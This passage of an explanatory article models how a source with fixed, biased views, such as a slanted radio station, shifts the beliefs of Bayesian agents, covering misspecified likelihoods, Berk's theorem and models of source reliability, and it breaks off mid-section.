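# Modelling how a source with fixed, biased views changes the opinions of Bayesian agents

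## The question and the parts of a model

A fixed-view source is an information source whose slant does not change in response to evidence or to its audience. It can be a party newspaper, an industry lobby, a state broadcaster or a chatbot. Economists, physicists and philosophers have built mathematical models of how long exposure to such a source affects people's opinions. In many of these models, people revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for combining existing beliefs with new evidence.

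In a hypothetical town, the only radio station broadcasts a crime bulletin every morning, and its owner wants listeners to think that crime in the town is rising. Crime is actually flat, but the bulletin reports a rise on six mornings out of ten. If crime were rising, it would report a rise on eight mornings out of ten, so the bulletins weakly reflect the facts, with a bias towards reporting a rise. What do the townspeople believe after listening every day for a year?

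Listeners can all follow Bayes' rule correctly and still reach different conclusions, because they make different assumptions about the station. By the end of the year, one may be certain that crime is rising, another may not have changed her opinion, and a third may have correctly concluded that crime is flat.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Modellers call the listeners agents. Suppose one agent begins the year thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that crime is rising. That starting probability is her prior. Expressed as odds, the probability of the claim divided by the probability of its negation, it is 1 to 4. She also needs a view of the station, and she takes it for an honest but fallible one, which would report a rise on 80 per cent of mornings if crime were rising and on 20 per cent if it were not. Those two figures are her likelihoods: the probabilities she assigns to a report, given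 each hypothesis about the world. Bayes' rule then reads

$$\frac{P(\text{rising}\mid\text{report})}{P(\text{not rising}\mid\text{report})}=\frac{P(\text{rising})}{P(\text{not rising})}\times\frac{P(\text{report}\mid\text{rising})}{P(\text{report}\mid\text{not rising})}$$

On the first morning that the station reports a rise, the last fraction is 80/20, or 4. Her odds were 1 to 4 and are now even, which is a probability of 50 per cent. This revised belief is her posterior, and it serves as her prior the next morning. A second report of a rise takes her odds to 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. If a quiet bulletin came next, the fraction would be 20/80 and her odds would return to even.

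Her update depends only on the ratio of the two likelihoods. If she had thought the station would report a rise on 8 per cent of mornings in one case and 2 per cent in the other, her belief would have changed by the same amount. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, call this property homogeneity and treat it as the mark of someone who completely trusts her account of how the reports arise. A person with doubts also reacts to how rare a message is. In their example, a work acquaintance emails to ask for money, and the request is so improbable that the recipient starts to suspect a scam.

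Multiplication becomes addition on a logarithmic scale. The log-odds of a claim are the natural logarithm of its odds, so even odds give 0 and the agent's prior odds of 1 to 4 give −1.39. Each report of a rise adds ln 4, or 1.39, and each quiet bulletin subtracts the same amount. A modeller can track her belief through the year by keeping a running total.

The total is right only if the reports are independent given the truth. If Tuesday's bulletin only repeats Monday's, an agent who adds 1.39 twice counts the same evidence twice.

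### The truth, the reports and the assumed link

Any model of the town has to state three things, and it is easy to run two of them together.

- What is true. Here, crime is flat.
- What the source sends. The station reports a rise on 80 per cent of mornings if crime is rising and on 60 per cent if it is not.
- What the agents think links the two. The agent above thinks the figures are 80 and 20.

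*A Bayesian Framework for Opinion Updates* (Martins, 2008) gives a recipe for building such models. One step specifies how a speaker turns an opinion into a statement, and a separate step specifies the probability that a listener assigns to that statement given each possible truth. The listener uses only the second to update her opinion. She has no access to the rule that generates the statements, and Bayes' rule doesn't require her likelihoods to match it. Her model is misspecified if it leaves out the true rule.

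The table compares three listeners who hear the same station for the same year. The daily figure is the average change in log-odds when 60 per cent of bulletins report a rise. For the trusting listener, that is 0.6 × 1.39 − 0.4 × 1.39.

| Listener | Assumed chance of a "rise" report if crime is rising | Assumed chance if it is not | Average daily change in log-odds | Change over 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
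| Trusts the station | 80% | 20% | +0.28 | about +101 |
| Thinks it worthless | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Knows its slant | 80% | 60% | −0.10 | about −38 |

The trusting listener becomes certain that crime is rising, which is false, while the dismissive listener's belief stays at 20 per cent. The listener who knows the station's slant becomes almost certain that crime is not rising, even though the station's owner wanted her to believe the opposite. She treats a report of a rise as weak evidence because the station reports rises so often. A quiet bulletin is stronger evidence that crime is not rising, because it is half as likely when crime is rising as when it is not.

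Her case generalises. An agent whose likelihoods match the source's real habits moves towards the truth on average, or doesn't move if the reports carry no information. Slant misleads a Bayesian only when the agent is wrong about how the source behaves, so a model needs to specify both the source's behaviour and what the agents believe about it.

A source can do harm even when everyone knows it is biased. *Persistent Media Bias* (Baron, 2004) argues that rational citizens are more sceptical of potentially biased news and rely on it less in their decisions. A listener who dismisses the source avoids being misled, but loses evidence that a better-informed listener can use.

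### Three kinds of fixed-view source

Bias is the difference between what a source reports on average and what is true. A source can be biased in several ways, which require different likelihoods.

The simplest way for a source to be biased is to repeat a single claim. Such a station would report a rise every morning, whatever the police figures showed. An agent who knows this assigns the report a probability of 1 under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and she learns nothing. An agent who treats each bulletin as a new, honest finding adds 1.39 to her log-odds every day, indefinitely.

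A source may instead send noisy reports that lean one way, as the town's station does. If the bulletin gives a figure for the change in crime, the usual form is

$$r_t=\theta+b+\varepsilon_t$$

where $\theta$ is the true change, $b$ is the bias and $\varepsilon_t$ is a random error that averages out over time. A year of listening tells the agents the sum $\theta+b$ quite accurately. It does not tell them how to divide it. If the average report is a rise of 3 per cent, that fits an honest station in a town where crime is up by 3 per cent, and it fits equally well a station that adds 3 points in a town where nothing has changed. More bulletins do not help. The agents need to know $b$ already, or to have some other evidence about $\theta$.

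The last kind of source passes on only the true findings that suit it. Suppose the police publish figures for twenty districts, showing that crime has gone up in ten and down in ten, and a news station reports only the ten increases. A listener who knew how the station chose its reports could infer the ten decreases from its silence, but one who thinks she is hearing a random sample will conclude that crime is rising all over town. Economists of the media make a similar distinction between distorting facts and selecting them. The propagandist models in the philosophy of science involve only selection, with an interested party circulating real but hand-picked studies.

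### One lasting question or many separate ones

The town's bulletins all bear on one question that stays open all year, so their effects add up. If the station instead took up a new question each day, such as whether last night's warehouse fire was arson or whether the mayor's nephew won a contract fairly, each belief would start from its own prior and only one bulletin would shift it. After a year of slanted bulletins, the agents would hold 365 slightly wrong opinions, rather than the one extreme opinion that the trusting listener formed when every bulletin addressed the same question.

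Separate questions also tend to get answered. The fire brigade publishes its findings, and listeners can check the station's story against them. Over time, they can form a belief about how often the station is right (its perceived accuracy) and use it to judge the next story. They can't check the station this way on a lasting question that is never settled.

Even with one question, a modeller has to decide how many pieces of evidence a year contains. Sobkowicz (2017), in *Opinion dynamics model based on cognitive biases*, concedes that some of his simulated results need tens of thousands of encounters with a source. He calls 50,000 unrealistic if an encounter means a major speech or an important article, but the number is easier to defend if every passing remark and headline counts. The town's 365 bulletins might contain a dozen new facts. A model that counts 365 pieces of evidence will then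 overstate how far even the trusting listener should move.

### Exact and Bayesian-inspired agents

An exact Bayesian agent multiplies her whole prior by her whole likelihood, keeps the entire posterior and uses it as her next prior. "Exact" means only that she does this calculation without approximation, so her likelihood may still be badly wrong.

Many agents in the literature apply Bayes' rule more loosely, and their creators say so. In *Bayesian Updating Rules in Continuous Opinion Dynamics Models* (Martins 2008, published in a journal in 2009), agents exchange estimates of some quantity. After each exchange, an agent keeps at most the average and spread of its distribution, so its prior for the next exchange is not the posterior from the last. Martins stresses that they "are not Bayesian agents". He used Bayes' rule to find reasonable rules of interaction, which the agents follow mechanically.

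In a 2017 preprint, Sobkowicz described his model as "using Bayesian updating". In the journal version, *Opinion Dynamics Model Based on Cognitive Biases of Complex Agents* (2018), he called the framework "not Bayesian in a strict sense" because it uses filters, which are rules by which an agent ignores, avoids or weakens some reports before or while updating on them. In his model, a filter can come from outside influence or a fixed internal bias, and need not be related to the agent's prior.

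The distinction between exact Bayesian updating and rules that only resemble it limits what a result can prove. A correctly informed agent is guaranteed to drift towards the truth under exact updating, but not necessarily under a Bayesian-inspired rule. If a simulated town splits into hostile camps under such a rule, nobody can conclude that rational people would split, because the rule's shortcuts may have caused it.

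There is still a decent case for the shortcuts. In *Agent mental models and Bayesian rules as a tool*, Martins (2021) points out that perfect Bayesian reasoning would require infinite abilities, and defends a "soft" use of the theory that borrows its structure to describe people with limited abilities. His earlier framework paper shows how quickly the demands grow, since a fully rational agent would have to model how her neighbours reach their opinions, including how they model her.

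We also have to specify an agent's likelihood before we can say whether she is Bayesian. Someone who under-reacts to the station's reports looks irrational if we assume that she accepts the station's own description of how it works, but she may be applying Bayes' rule exactly to a more sceptical description. Noor and Yang build their theory on this possibility. They require a plausible story about why the agent's description differs from the stated one, because otherwise an analyst could explain almost any behaviour as Bayesian.

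### Where the models come from

The oldest models do not use Bayes' rule. In 1956 the social psychologist French described a group whose members repeatedly move to the average of the opinions they can see, and DeGroot generalised the scheme in 1974. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) traces the work that followed. A member who gives weight only to his own opinion is called a stubborn agent, and he influences others without ever changing his opinion. If the group has only one stubborn agent and his influence reaches everyone, directly or through others, the whole group typically ends up agreeing with him. In 1964 Abelson thought universal agreement was far too common an outcome and wondered "what on earth one must assume" to get lasting division. Taylor offered one answer in 1968 by adding communication sources, such as mass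 media, whose opinions stay constant.

Physicists took up the voter model, in which a randomly chosen agent copies the opinion of a random neighbour instead of averaging opinions. Clifford and Sudbury devised it in 1973 to model competition between species. Stubborn agents in this model are called zealots. In 2003, Mobilia studied a single zealot among infinitely many voters, and *Opinion Dynamics with Random Actions and a Stubborn Agent* (2019) belongs to the same line of work. According to the review *Opinion dynamics* by Sîrbu, Loreto and colleagues (2016), even a small proportion of zealots can prevent consensus.

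Economists first modelled the supply of slanted news. In Baron's theory, the bias originates with journalists, who have private information from their investigations, and it persists even when owners seek profit and outlets compete. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's 2006 model, which focuses on the audience, readers are unsure of an outlet's quality and use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs about it as well as about the news. Bayesian studies of testimony examine the same problem with a single witness, who may be mistaken or lying.

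A modeller can combine all of this in an agent-based simulation, where a computer updates many individually specified agents over time. Martins introduced Bayes' rule to these simulations in *Continuous Opinions and Discrete Actions in Opinion Dynamics Problems* (2007). The agents in that model hold graded beliefs but see only which of two options their neighbours prefer, and populations that start out moderate drift to extreme opinions. The practice spread slowly, and in 2018 Sobkowicz wrote that agent-based modellers still seldom used Bayesian updating.

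## The baseline: agents who take the source at face value

Suppose the town's station stops consulting the police figures and reports a rise in crime on nine mornings out of ten, whatever happened the day before. Its listeners don't know this. They treat each bulletin as an honest report that is right 60 per cent of the time, and update their beliefs using Bayes' rule. This is the simplest model of a source with fixed views, and its long-run results follow from a few lines of algebra.

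### A yes/no question

Call the claim that crime is rising H, and suppose that it is false. The source asserts H with frequency $b$ and denies it the rest of the time, regardless of the truth. The agents think that each report is right with probability $r$, the source's perceived accuracy, and they never revise that figure. In their view a report of H is $r/(1-r)$ times as likely if H is true as if it is false. It therefore adds $\ln\frac{r}{1-r}$ to their log-odds, and a report of not-H subtracts the same amount. The average change per report, or drift, is

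$$b\ln\frac{r}{1-r}-(1-b)\ln\frac{r}{1-r}=(2b-1)\ln\frac{r}{1-r}$$

The formula depends only on how one-sided the source is (the first factor) and how much the agents trust it (the second), not on the truth. If either factor is zero, the source has no effect on average.

For the station, $b=0.9$ and $r=0.6$, so the drift is 0.8 × 0.405, or about 0.32 per report. An agent who starts with a probability of 0.1 has log-odds of −2.20, so the average agent crosses even odds after about seven reports. To cross, an agent needs six more reports for H than against it, so she has a 53 per cent chance of crossing on the sixth morning, the earliest possible. After thirty reports, the average agent is more than 99.9 per cent sure that crime is rising.

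Her model fits those thirty reports badly. Even if H were true, she would expect about 18 of them to assert it, and she has heard about 27. Under her model, the chance of hearing that many is around 3 in 10,000. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, points out that such an agent becomes surer of her conclusion even as her observations become less probable under her model. She also still expects the station to report a rise on only six mornings in ten. She can revise only her view of crime, because she has fixed her view of how the reports arise.

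Some experimental evidence suggests that people can overlook a source's motives. In *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs* (2021), people rated the truth of news that other participants sent them. The senders' incentives did not raise or lower the ratings, although the receivers did take the senders' political party into account. This does not show that people believe whatever they hear for a year. Complete trust is best treated as a limiting case, as Noor and Yang do. The formula also doesn't apply to a source that selects among true findings, because what such a source can report depends on the facts.

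### Adding the agents' own experience

Townspeople also see things for themselves. Suppose that each agent has one relevant experience a day, independent of the bulletins, which points to the truth with probability $q$, and that she judges $q$ correctly. The truth is not-H, so her experience lowers her log-odds on average. The total drift per day is

$$(2b-1)\ln\frac{r}{1-r}-(2q-1)\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

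With $q=0.65$, experience subtracts 0.19 a day and the station adds 0.32, so belief in H moves towards 1. With $q=0.7$, experience subtracts 0.34 a day, slightly more than the station adds, so belief moves towards 0. The outcome switches at a $q$ of about 0.696.

At 0.65, the agent ends up believing the station even though she trusts her own experience more and the station's reports contain no information. This happens because the station is so consistent. An honest source that was right 60 per cent of the time would depart from its usual report on four mornings in ten, but the station does so on only one.

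The sign of the drift determines only the long-run outcome. At $q=0.7$ the total drift is about −0.015 a day, whereas the random variation in one day's evidence has a standard deviation of about 0.8. It takes more than 3,000 days for the drift to outweigh the accumulated random variation. After a year, roughly three agents in ten think H more likely than not, so a modeller who ran a simulation for one year could easily conclude that the town had divided permanently.

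The calculation also assumes that experience is independent and unbiased. In *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024) give their agents a similar private check, made up of reasoning and direct experience, but the agents believe it is unbiased even when it isn't. If years of crime bulletins led townspeople to read every broken window as a burglary, their experience would no longer counteract the station's bias.

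Economists also use the sign of a drift to analyse more complicated cases. Bohren and Hauser (2021), in *Learning with Heterogeneous Misspecified Models*, give a simple criterion for the long-run beliefs of people who misinterpret information, including information from one another. When an agent's choices determine what she observes, as with a listener who changes station whenever she changes her mind, her belief may never settle. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) uses the pattern of signs among the drifts to classify when belief converges and when it cycles.

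### A quantity in place of a yes/no question

Now suppose the agents are estimating how much crime has changed, in percentage points. The source again reports the true change $\theta$ plus a bias $b$ and random error, so $b$ is now measured in percentage points instead of as a frequency. The agents think the source has no bias, and they also have unbiased experience of their own.

They weigh each kind of evidence by its perceived precision, which is 1 divided by the variance they expect its errors to have. Write $\tau_s$ for the precision of one report and $\tau_e$ for that of one day's experience. If an agent starts with an estimate $m_0$ held with precision $\tau_0$, and errors are normally distributed, her estimate after $n$ days is

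$$m_n=\frac{\tau_0m_0+n\tau_s\bar{s}_n+n\tau_e\bar{e}_n}{\tau_0+n(\tau_s+\tau_e)}$$

where $\bar{s}_n$ and $\bar{e}_n$ are the averages of the reports and of her experience. Over time her starting estimate stops mattering, the reports average out at $\theta+b$ and her experience at $\theta$. Her lasting error is therefore

$$b\,\frac{\tau_s}{\tau_s+\tau_e}$$

Suppose that crime is flat and the station adds 3 points. The agents expect the station's errors to have a standard deviation of 2 points (a precision of 0.25) and the errors in their own experience to have a standard deviation of 4 points (a precision of 0.0625). The station's share of the total precision is 0.8, so they come to believe that crime has risen by 2.4 per cent. After a year, the standard deviation of their belief is only 0.09 points, and their actual error is more than 25 times as large.

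When estimating a quantity, the agents therefore settle between the source's figure and what their own experience suggests, whereas on the yes/no question one of the two entirely determined their final belief. This is because a report about a quantity shifts an agent's estimate more the further it is from that estimate. As she moves towards the station's figure, its bulletins shift her estimate less and her own experience shifts it back more, until the two effects balance. With a yes/no question, a report of H adds 0.405 to her log-odds whether she doubts H or is already sure of it, so the effect doesn't weaken as she becomes more confident. There is also no intermediate answer at which she could stop, since a belief of 50 per cent is only uncertainty between the two answers.

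A modeller who turns a question of degree into a yes/no question for convenience therefore builds in the extreme result. The same source can make agents certain in a model of whether crime is rising, but leave them moderately wrong in a model of how much it is rising.

### Berk's theorem

Both results are cases of a theorem about Bayesians with misspecified models. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, asked where belief goes when an agent may have ruled out the process that really generates her observations. It goes to whichever of her hypotheses come closest to that process, with closeness measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $p$ is the true distribution of her observations and $p_k$ is the distribution she expects under hypothesis $k$, the divergence is

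$$D(p\,\|\,p_k)=\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{p_k(x)}$$

This is the average log-likelihood that she loses per observation by expecting $p_k$ when the observations follow $p$. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping $p$ and $p_k$ generally changes its value, so it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense.

For a finite list of hypotheses and independent observations $x_1,x_2,\dots$ from $p$, the theorem is

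$$P(K^*\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)\to 1,\qquad K^*=\underset{k:\,P(k)>0}{\arg\min}\;D(p\,\|\,p_k)$$

with probability 1. The set $K^*$ contains the best-fitting hypotheses among those to which the agent gave some chance at the start. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, illustrate it with a fair coin and an agent who allows only four possible chances of heads: 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. She becomes certain of 0.6, which is wrong but closer than the rest.

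Liang shows informally why this divergence is the right measure. The log-odds between two hypotheses are a running total of log-likelihood ratios. By the law of large numbers, the average of those ratios approaches the difference between the two divergences, which is the drift. Divergences add across independent kinds of evidence, so the town's yes/no cases fit in a short table.

| What the agents observe | Divergence from H | Divergence from not-H | Belief settles on |
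|---|---|---|---|
| Station only | 0.226 | 0.551 | H |
| Station, and experience that is right 65% of the time | 0.412 | 0.551 | H |
| Station, and experience that is right 70% of the time | 0.565 | 0.551 | not-H |

In the first row, the difference is 0.32, the drift found earlier. None of the divergences is zero, because the agents have no hypothesis under which the station reports a rise nine times in ten. An agent who could consider the hypothesis "the station always leans that way" would assign it most of her probability, and could then base her opinion about crime on her own experience.

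For the continuous case, the divergence between two normal distributions with the same variance is half the precision times the squared gap between their means. If the agents expect the true change to be $m$, the total is

$$\tfrac12\tau_s(m-\theta-b)^2+\tfrac12\tau_e(m-\theta)^2$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives $m=\theta+b\tau_s/(\tau_s+\tau_e)$, which is the precision-share formula again. The agents can pick any value of $m$, so the best fit falls between the source's figure and the truth.

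Esponda and Pouzo show that belief in worse-fitting hypotheses shrinks roughly exponentially, at a rate set by the gap in divergence between them and the best-fitting one. In the bottom row of the table, that gap is 0.015, which is why so many agents are still wrong after a year. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) derives rates for much richer models.

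Berk also showed that belief may never settle if several hypotheses fit equally well. In Esponda and Pouzo's example, an agent watches tosses of a fair coin but thinks the probability of heads must be either 0.25 or 0.75. Her log-odds have no drift, so she swings for ever between being almost sure of one value and almost sure of the other. Listeners' beliefs about crime would swing in the same way if their experience had an accuracy of exactly 0.696.

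Ties become more common when agents are uncertain about the source's bias as well as about the truth, because the bulletins reveal only the sum $\theta+b$. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, shows that Bayesian updating can still favour the perfect fits that need fewer exact coincidences. In Jin's example, a worker with a stalled career comes to blame her lack of ability. The explanation that she is able but her circumstances exactly cancel her ability fits equally well, but it needs two coincidences instead of one. This preference doesn't help the townspeople divide the sum between crime and slant, because every division needs just one coincidence, that the two numbers add up to the right total.

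The theorem concerns exact Bayesian updating. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) gives an example in which an agent who departs from Bayes' rule converges to the correct causal model and a Bayesian does not. Being more cautious about all evidence would not be enough, because an agent who shrank every change in her log-odds by the same fraction would still drift in the same direction, only more slowly.

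### A bias the agents know

If the agents know that the station adds 3 points, they subtract 3 from every figure and the lasting error disappears. The station is then useful to them. With the precisions above, a year of corrected bulletins and experience leaves a standard deviation of 0.09 points, compared with 0.21 for experience alone. In the yes/no case, agents who know that the station's reports have nothing to do with the facts ignore them.

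A source with a known bias can even be preferable to a better-informed source whose bias is unknown. Sethi and Yildiz (2016) give the example of choosing reviewers for a promotion. A senior generalist whose habits of judgement everybody knows may be more informative than a young specialist who knows the field better but whose leanings are unknown.

The part of the bias that the agents get wrong, however small, causes a proportionate error in their estimate. If they subtract 2 points when the station adds 3, the remaining 1 point enters the precision-share formula and leaves an error of 0.8.

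If the question is yes/no, listeners can underestimate the source's bias and still learn the truth, up to a threshold. In an exercise by Liang, a news source receives signals that are right three times in four. It passes on every signal for A but misreports some signals for B as signals for A. The truth is B, and listeners believe that the source misreports half of the signals for B. They still learn the truth if the share it actually misreports is below about 69 per cent, but above that they become certain of A.

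He, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Misspecified Model Estimation and Its Impact on Predictions*, apply the same reasoning to a voter who follows several outlets. The voter is sure that he knows the biases of the traditional ones, and he is wrong. Each period brings a fresh issue, whose true value is drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1. The size of his lasting error is

$$\left|\frac{\sum_j\nu_j\delta_j}{1+\sum_j\nu_j}\right|$$

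where $\nu_j$ is the precision of traditional outlet $j$ and $\delta_j$ is his mistake about its bias. The 1 is the precision of what he knows about an issue before hearing any news.

Adding new outlets does not reduce this error. The voter has no fixed view of their biases, so he estimates them by comparing the new outlets with the ones he thinks he understands. An unbiased new outlet then looks biased to him, in the direction opposite to his own error.

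Making a traditional outlet more precise can leave a voter worse off. If he relies on a single outlet and misjudges its bias by 1 unit, raising its precision from 1 to 4 cuts the random part of his expected squared error from 0.5 to 0.2 but raises the systematic part from 0.25 to 0.64, so the total rises from 0.75 to 0.84. He et al. conclude that fact-checkers should give priority to new outlets, where extra accuracy always helps. This conclusion depends on the voter never revising his view of the traditional outlets.

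### Static and changing worlds

All the town's agents so far have assumed that the true value doesn't change, so each new report of a quantity counts for less than the one before. With the precisions above and no starting estimate, the first bulletin has a weight of 0.8 divided by 1, and the bulletin on day 365 has a weight of 0.8 divided by 365. If the station's figure then jumped by 10 points, the next bulletin would move the agent's estimate by about 0.02 points.

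On a yes/no question, each report changes the log-odds by the same amount, but the total becomes very hard to reverse. After a year of listening only to the station, the average agent has log-odds of about 116. Bringing her back to even odds would take 287 consecutive reports against H.

Agents who think that the truth can change behave quite differently. Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, derive the exact rule for a yes/no question whose answer switches with probability $h$ before each new piece of evidence. Let $L_{n-1}$ be the agent's log-odds after the last piece and $\ell_n$ the log-likelihood ratio of the new one. Then

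$$L_n=\psi(L_{n-1})+\ell_n,\qquad \psi(L)=L+\ln\!\left(\frac{1-h}{h}+e^{-L}\right)-\ln\!\left(\frac{1-h}{h}+e^{L}\right)$$

The function $\psi$ discounts an agent's old belief $L$ to allow for the chance that it is out of date. With $h=0$, $\psi$ leaves $L$ unchanged and the rule simply accumulates evidence. With $h=0.5$, the old belief has no effect, as when each day brings a new and unrelated question. For $h$ between these values, the magnitude of the belief carried forward never exceeds $\ln\frac{1-h}{h}$.

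If the station's listeners have an $h$ of 0.05, they expect a switch about once every twenty days. Even if every bulletin asserted H, their belief in H would level off at about 91 per cent. Four contrary bulletins would then bring it below 50 per cent.

People seem to make some adjustment of this kind. Glaze and colleagues asked volunteers to judge which of two triangles was the source of a series of stars, and changed how often the source switched without telling them. The switching rates implied by the volunteers' choices had a correlation of 0.72 with the real ones, so they adapted, though imperfectly. This task is very different from following the news, so we can't infer a person's $h$ for crime or climate from it.

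The quantity that agents estimate can also drift. In *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* (2018), for example, agents track a number that each period equals a fraction of its previous value plus a random shock. Old evidence becomes less informative over time, so agents always give new reports some weight and can follow real changes.

Agents who expect the true figure to change can still carry a lasting error. If the figure wanders with no tendency to return to an average, a source with a constant, unrecognised bias leaves an average error of $b\tau_s/(\tau_s+\tau_e)$, the same as in the static case. If the figure does tend to return to an average that the agents know, the source's reports move them less and the error is smaller. Expecting change makes agents respond quickly when a source alters its reports, which a source with fixed views doesn't do.

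## Setting how far agents trust the source

The agents in the baseline either took the station at face value or knew its bias exactly. Many listeners would instead think the station may be honest but have doubts. The modeller then has to set the source's credibility, the probability or weight an agent gives to its reports being informative about the truth.

The baseline agents thought the station was right only 60 per cent of the time, but a month of bulletins still made them almost certain, so lowering the perceived accuracy of each report is not enough. We also need to know what an agent thinks the station would do if it were dishonest. Two agents can give a source the same credibility and end up with very different beliefs if they disagree about what it would do when dishonest.

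### A source that is either reliable or not

*Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) offers a simple way to model this kind of doubt. In our example, the agent thinks the station is reliable with probability $\rho$. A reliable station asserts H (the claim that crime is rising) if H is true and denies it if H is false. An unreliable station ignores the facts and asserts H with probability $a$, independently each time. Initially, the agent's opinion of the station is independent of her opinion of H.

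Suppose the source asserts H $n$ times in a row. If H is true, the probability of this is $\rho+(1-\rho)a^n$, because a reliable source is certain to do it and an unreliable one does it with probability $a^n$. If H is false, only an unreliable source could do it, so the probability is $(1-\rho)a^n$. For an agent whose prior is $h$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(H\mid n\text{ assertions})=\frac{h\left(\rho+(1-\rho)a^n\right)}{h\rho+(1-\rho)a^n}$$

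Suppose an agent has a prior of 0.3 and thinks the station is as likely to be reliable as not, so $\rho$ is 0.5. If she thinks an unreliable station would toss a fair coin every morning ($a=0.5$), one report of a rise takes her belief to 0.56, and five in a row take it to 0.93. If she thinks an unreliable station would report a rise every morning ($a=1$), the first report takes her belief to 0.46, and further reports of a rise don't change it.

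With $a=0.5$, an unreliable station reports like a fair coin, which rarely gives the same result five times running, so each repetition makes it more likely that the station is reliable. With $a=1$, the first report rules out only the possibility that the station is reliable and crime is not rising. Later reports rule out nothing more, because every remaining possibility predicts them.

Repetition therefore persuades only agents who have not considered that the source would say the same thing regardless. Even a modest suspicion limits its effect. If an agent gives probability $\pi$ to the source being one that always asserts H, endless repetition can take her belief no higher than

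$$\frac{h(\rho+\pi)}{h\rho+\pi}$$

With $\rho$ still at 0.5, a $\pi$ of 0.1 limits her belief to 0.72, and a $\pi$ of 0.01 limits it to 0.96.

The modeller must calculate the likelihood of the whole series of reports at once, because the agent's doubt is about the station, and the same station reports every morning. Working out the effect of one report and applying it again for each repetition is an easy mistake. With $a=1$, the first report is twice as likely if H is true as if it is false. Doubling the odds five times would raise the agent's probability for H to 0.93, when it should be 0.46.

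### Coins and fixed biases

Bovens and Hartmann prove that a second identical report from the same source always raises belief if $a$ is below 1. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects that unreliable sources seldom behave like coins. If a researcher computes the same correlation twice from the same data, the two results will agree whether or not the correlation is good evidence for the researcher's theory. In the coin model, that agreement would count as a sign of reliability.

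Claveau replaces the coin with a fixed bias whose direction the agent doesn't know. With probability $a$, an unreliable source always asserts H, and otherwise it always denies H. The first report has the same effect as in the coin model, but the second has none, since the agent already knew that the source would repeat itself. The parameter $a$ now describes the agent's uncertainty about the direction of the source's bias, rather than how the source's reports vary.

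The table compares these assumptions for an agent with a prior of 0.3 who gives the station a 50 per cent chance of being reliable.

| What she thinks the station does if it is unreliable | Belief after 1 report | After 5 | After 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a fair coin each morning | 0.56 | 0.93 | over 0.99 |
| Reports a rise on 90% of mornings | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| Has a fixed bias, equally likely to be either way | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
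| Reports a rise every morning | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Probably tosses a coin (40% overall), but may always report a rise (10% overall) | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

Claveau's version is usually the better choice for a fixed-view source, and if the agents know which side the source is on, $a$ should be close to 1. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, note that the results can depend heavily on $a$, but they follow Bovens and Hartmann in using 0.5 as a default. They defend the coin as a minimal picture of a source the agent knows little about. Listeners to a party's own radio station know more than that, so a modeller who keeps the default for them will exaggerate the effect of repetition.

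The same choice affects how a repeated claim compares with agreement between sources. Suppose the agent in the table hears from two unconnected stations that crime is rising. Each has a 50 per cent chance of being reliable, and an unreliable station picks each report by coin toss. Her belief rises to 0.79. If she instead hears the claim twice from one such station, her belief rises to 0.68, or only to 0.56 if she suspects a fixed bias rather than random reporting.

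Bovens and Hartmann found that a single source can be more persuasive than two. In one of their examples, the agent gives each source only a 20 per cent chance of being reliable and thinks that an unreliable one would seldom assert H. Two reports from the same source raise her probability for H from 0.5 to 0.80, while one report from each of two sources raises it only to 0.77. She expected the source to be erratic, so its consistency makes her trust it more. With Claveau's fixed biases, however, two fully independent sources always persuade more than one source heard twice.

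### When the source contradicts itself or claims too much

The original model assumes that a reliable source never makes a mistake, so a single contradiction reveals that a source is unreliable. Suppose the station reports a rise on nine mornings out of ten. If it reports a rise every morning for a week and then broadcasts a quiet bulletin, the agent concludes that it is unreliable, and her belief in H returns to exactly 0.3. Such a station has only a 4 per cent chance of reporting a rise on thirty mornings in a row. The formula is therefore unsuitable for a source that usually, but not always, gives the same report.

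Bovens and Hartmann call their all-or-nothing assumption "somewhat implausible", and suggest letting a reliable source make errors. Repeating a report can then eventually lower an agent's belief in it. Suppose the agent thinks that a reliable station is right on 80 per cent of mornings, while an unreliable one reports a rise on 90 per cent of them whatever the facts. If the station reports a rise every morning, her belief first climbs from 0.30 to a peak of 0.42 after two mornings. It then falls to 0.31 by the thirtieth, because a reliable station would almost certainly have reported no rise at least once by then.

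A source can also weaken its case by making several different claims. In Bovens and Hartmann's full model, the source reports things that are more likely if the hypothesis is true, rather than reporting on the hypothesis itself. Suppose the station reports that burglary is up and then that car theft is up. The agent gives each a 30 per cent chance of being true if crime in general is rising and a 10 per cent chance if it is not. She also thinks an unreliable station would make any such claim 90 per cent of the time. With a prior of 0.3 and $\rho$ at 0.5, the burglary report raises her belief in a general rise to 0.34, but the car theft report lowers it to 0.32. A reliable station would rarely have two such increases to report, so the second claim mainly makes her doubt the station's reliability.

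### A bias of unknown size

When the question is one of degree, such as how much crime has changed, the agent can be unsure how large the source's bias is. As before, each report is the true change in crime $\theta$ plus a fixed bias $b$ and a new random error. The agent's prior for $\theta$ has mean $m_0$ and variance $\sigma_0^2$. Her prior for $b$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma_\beta^2$, and she treats $b$ as independent of $\theta$. The random errors have variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, and both priors and the errors are normal.

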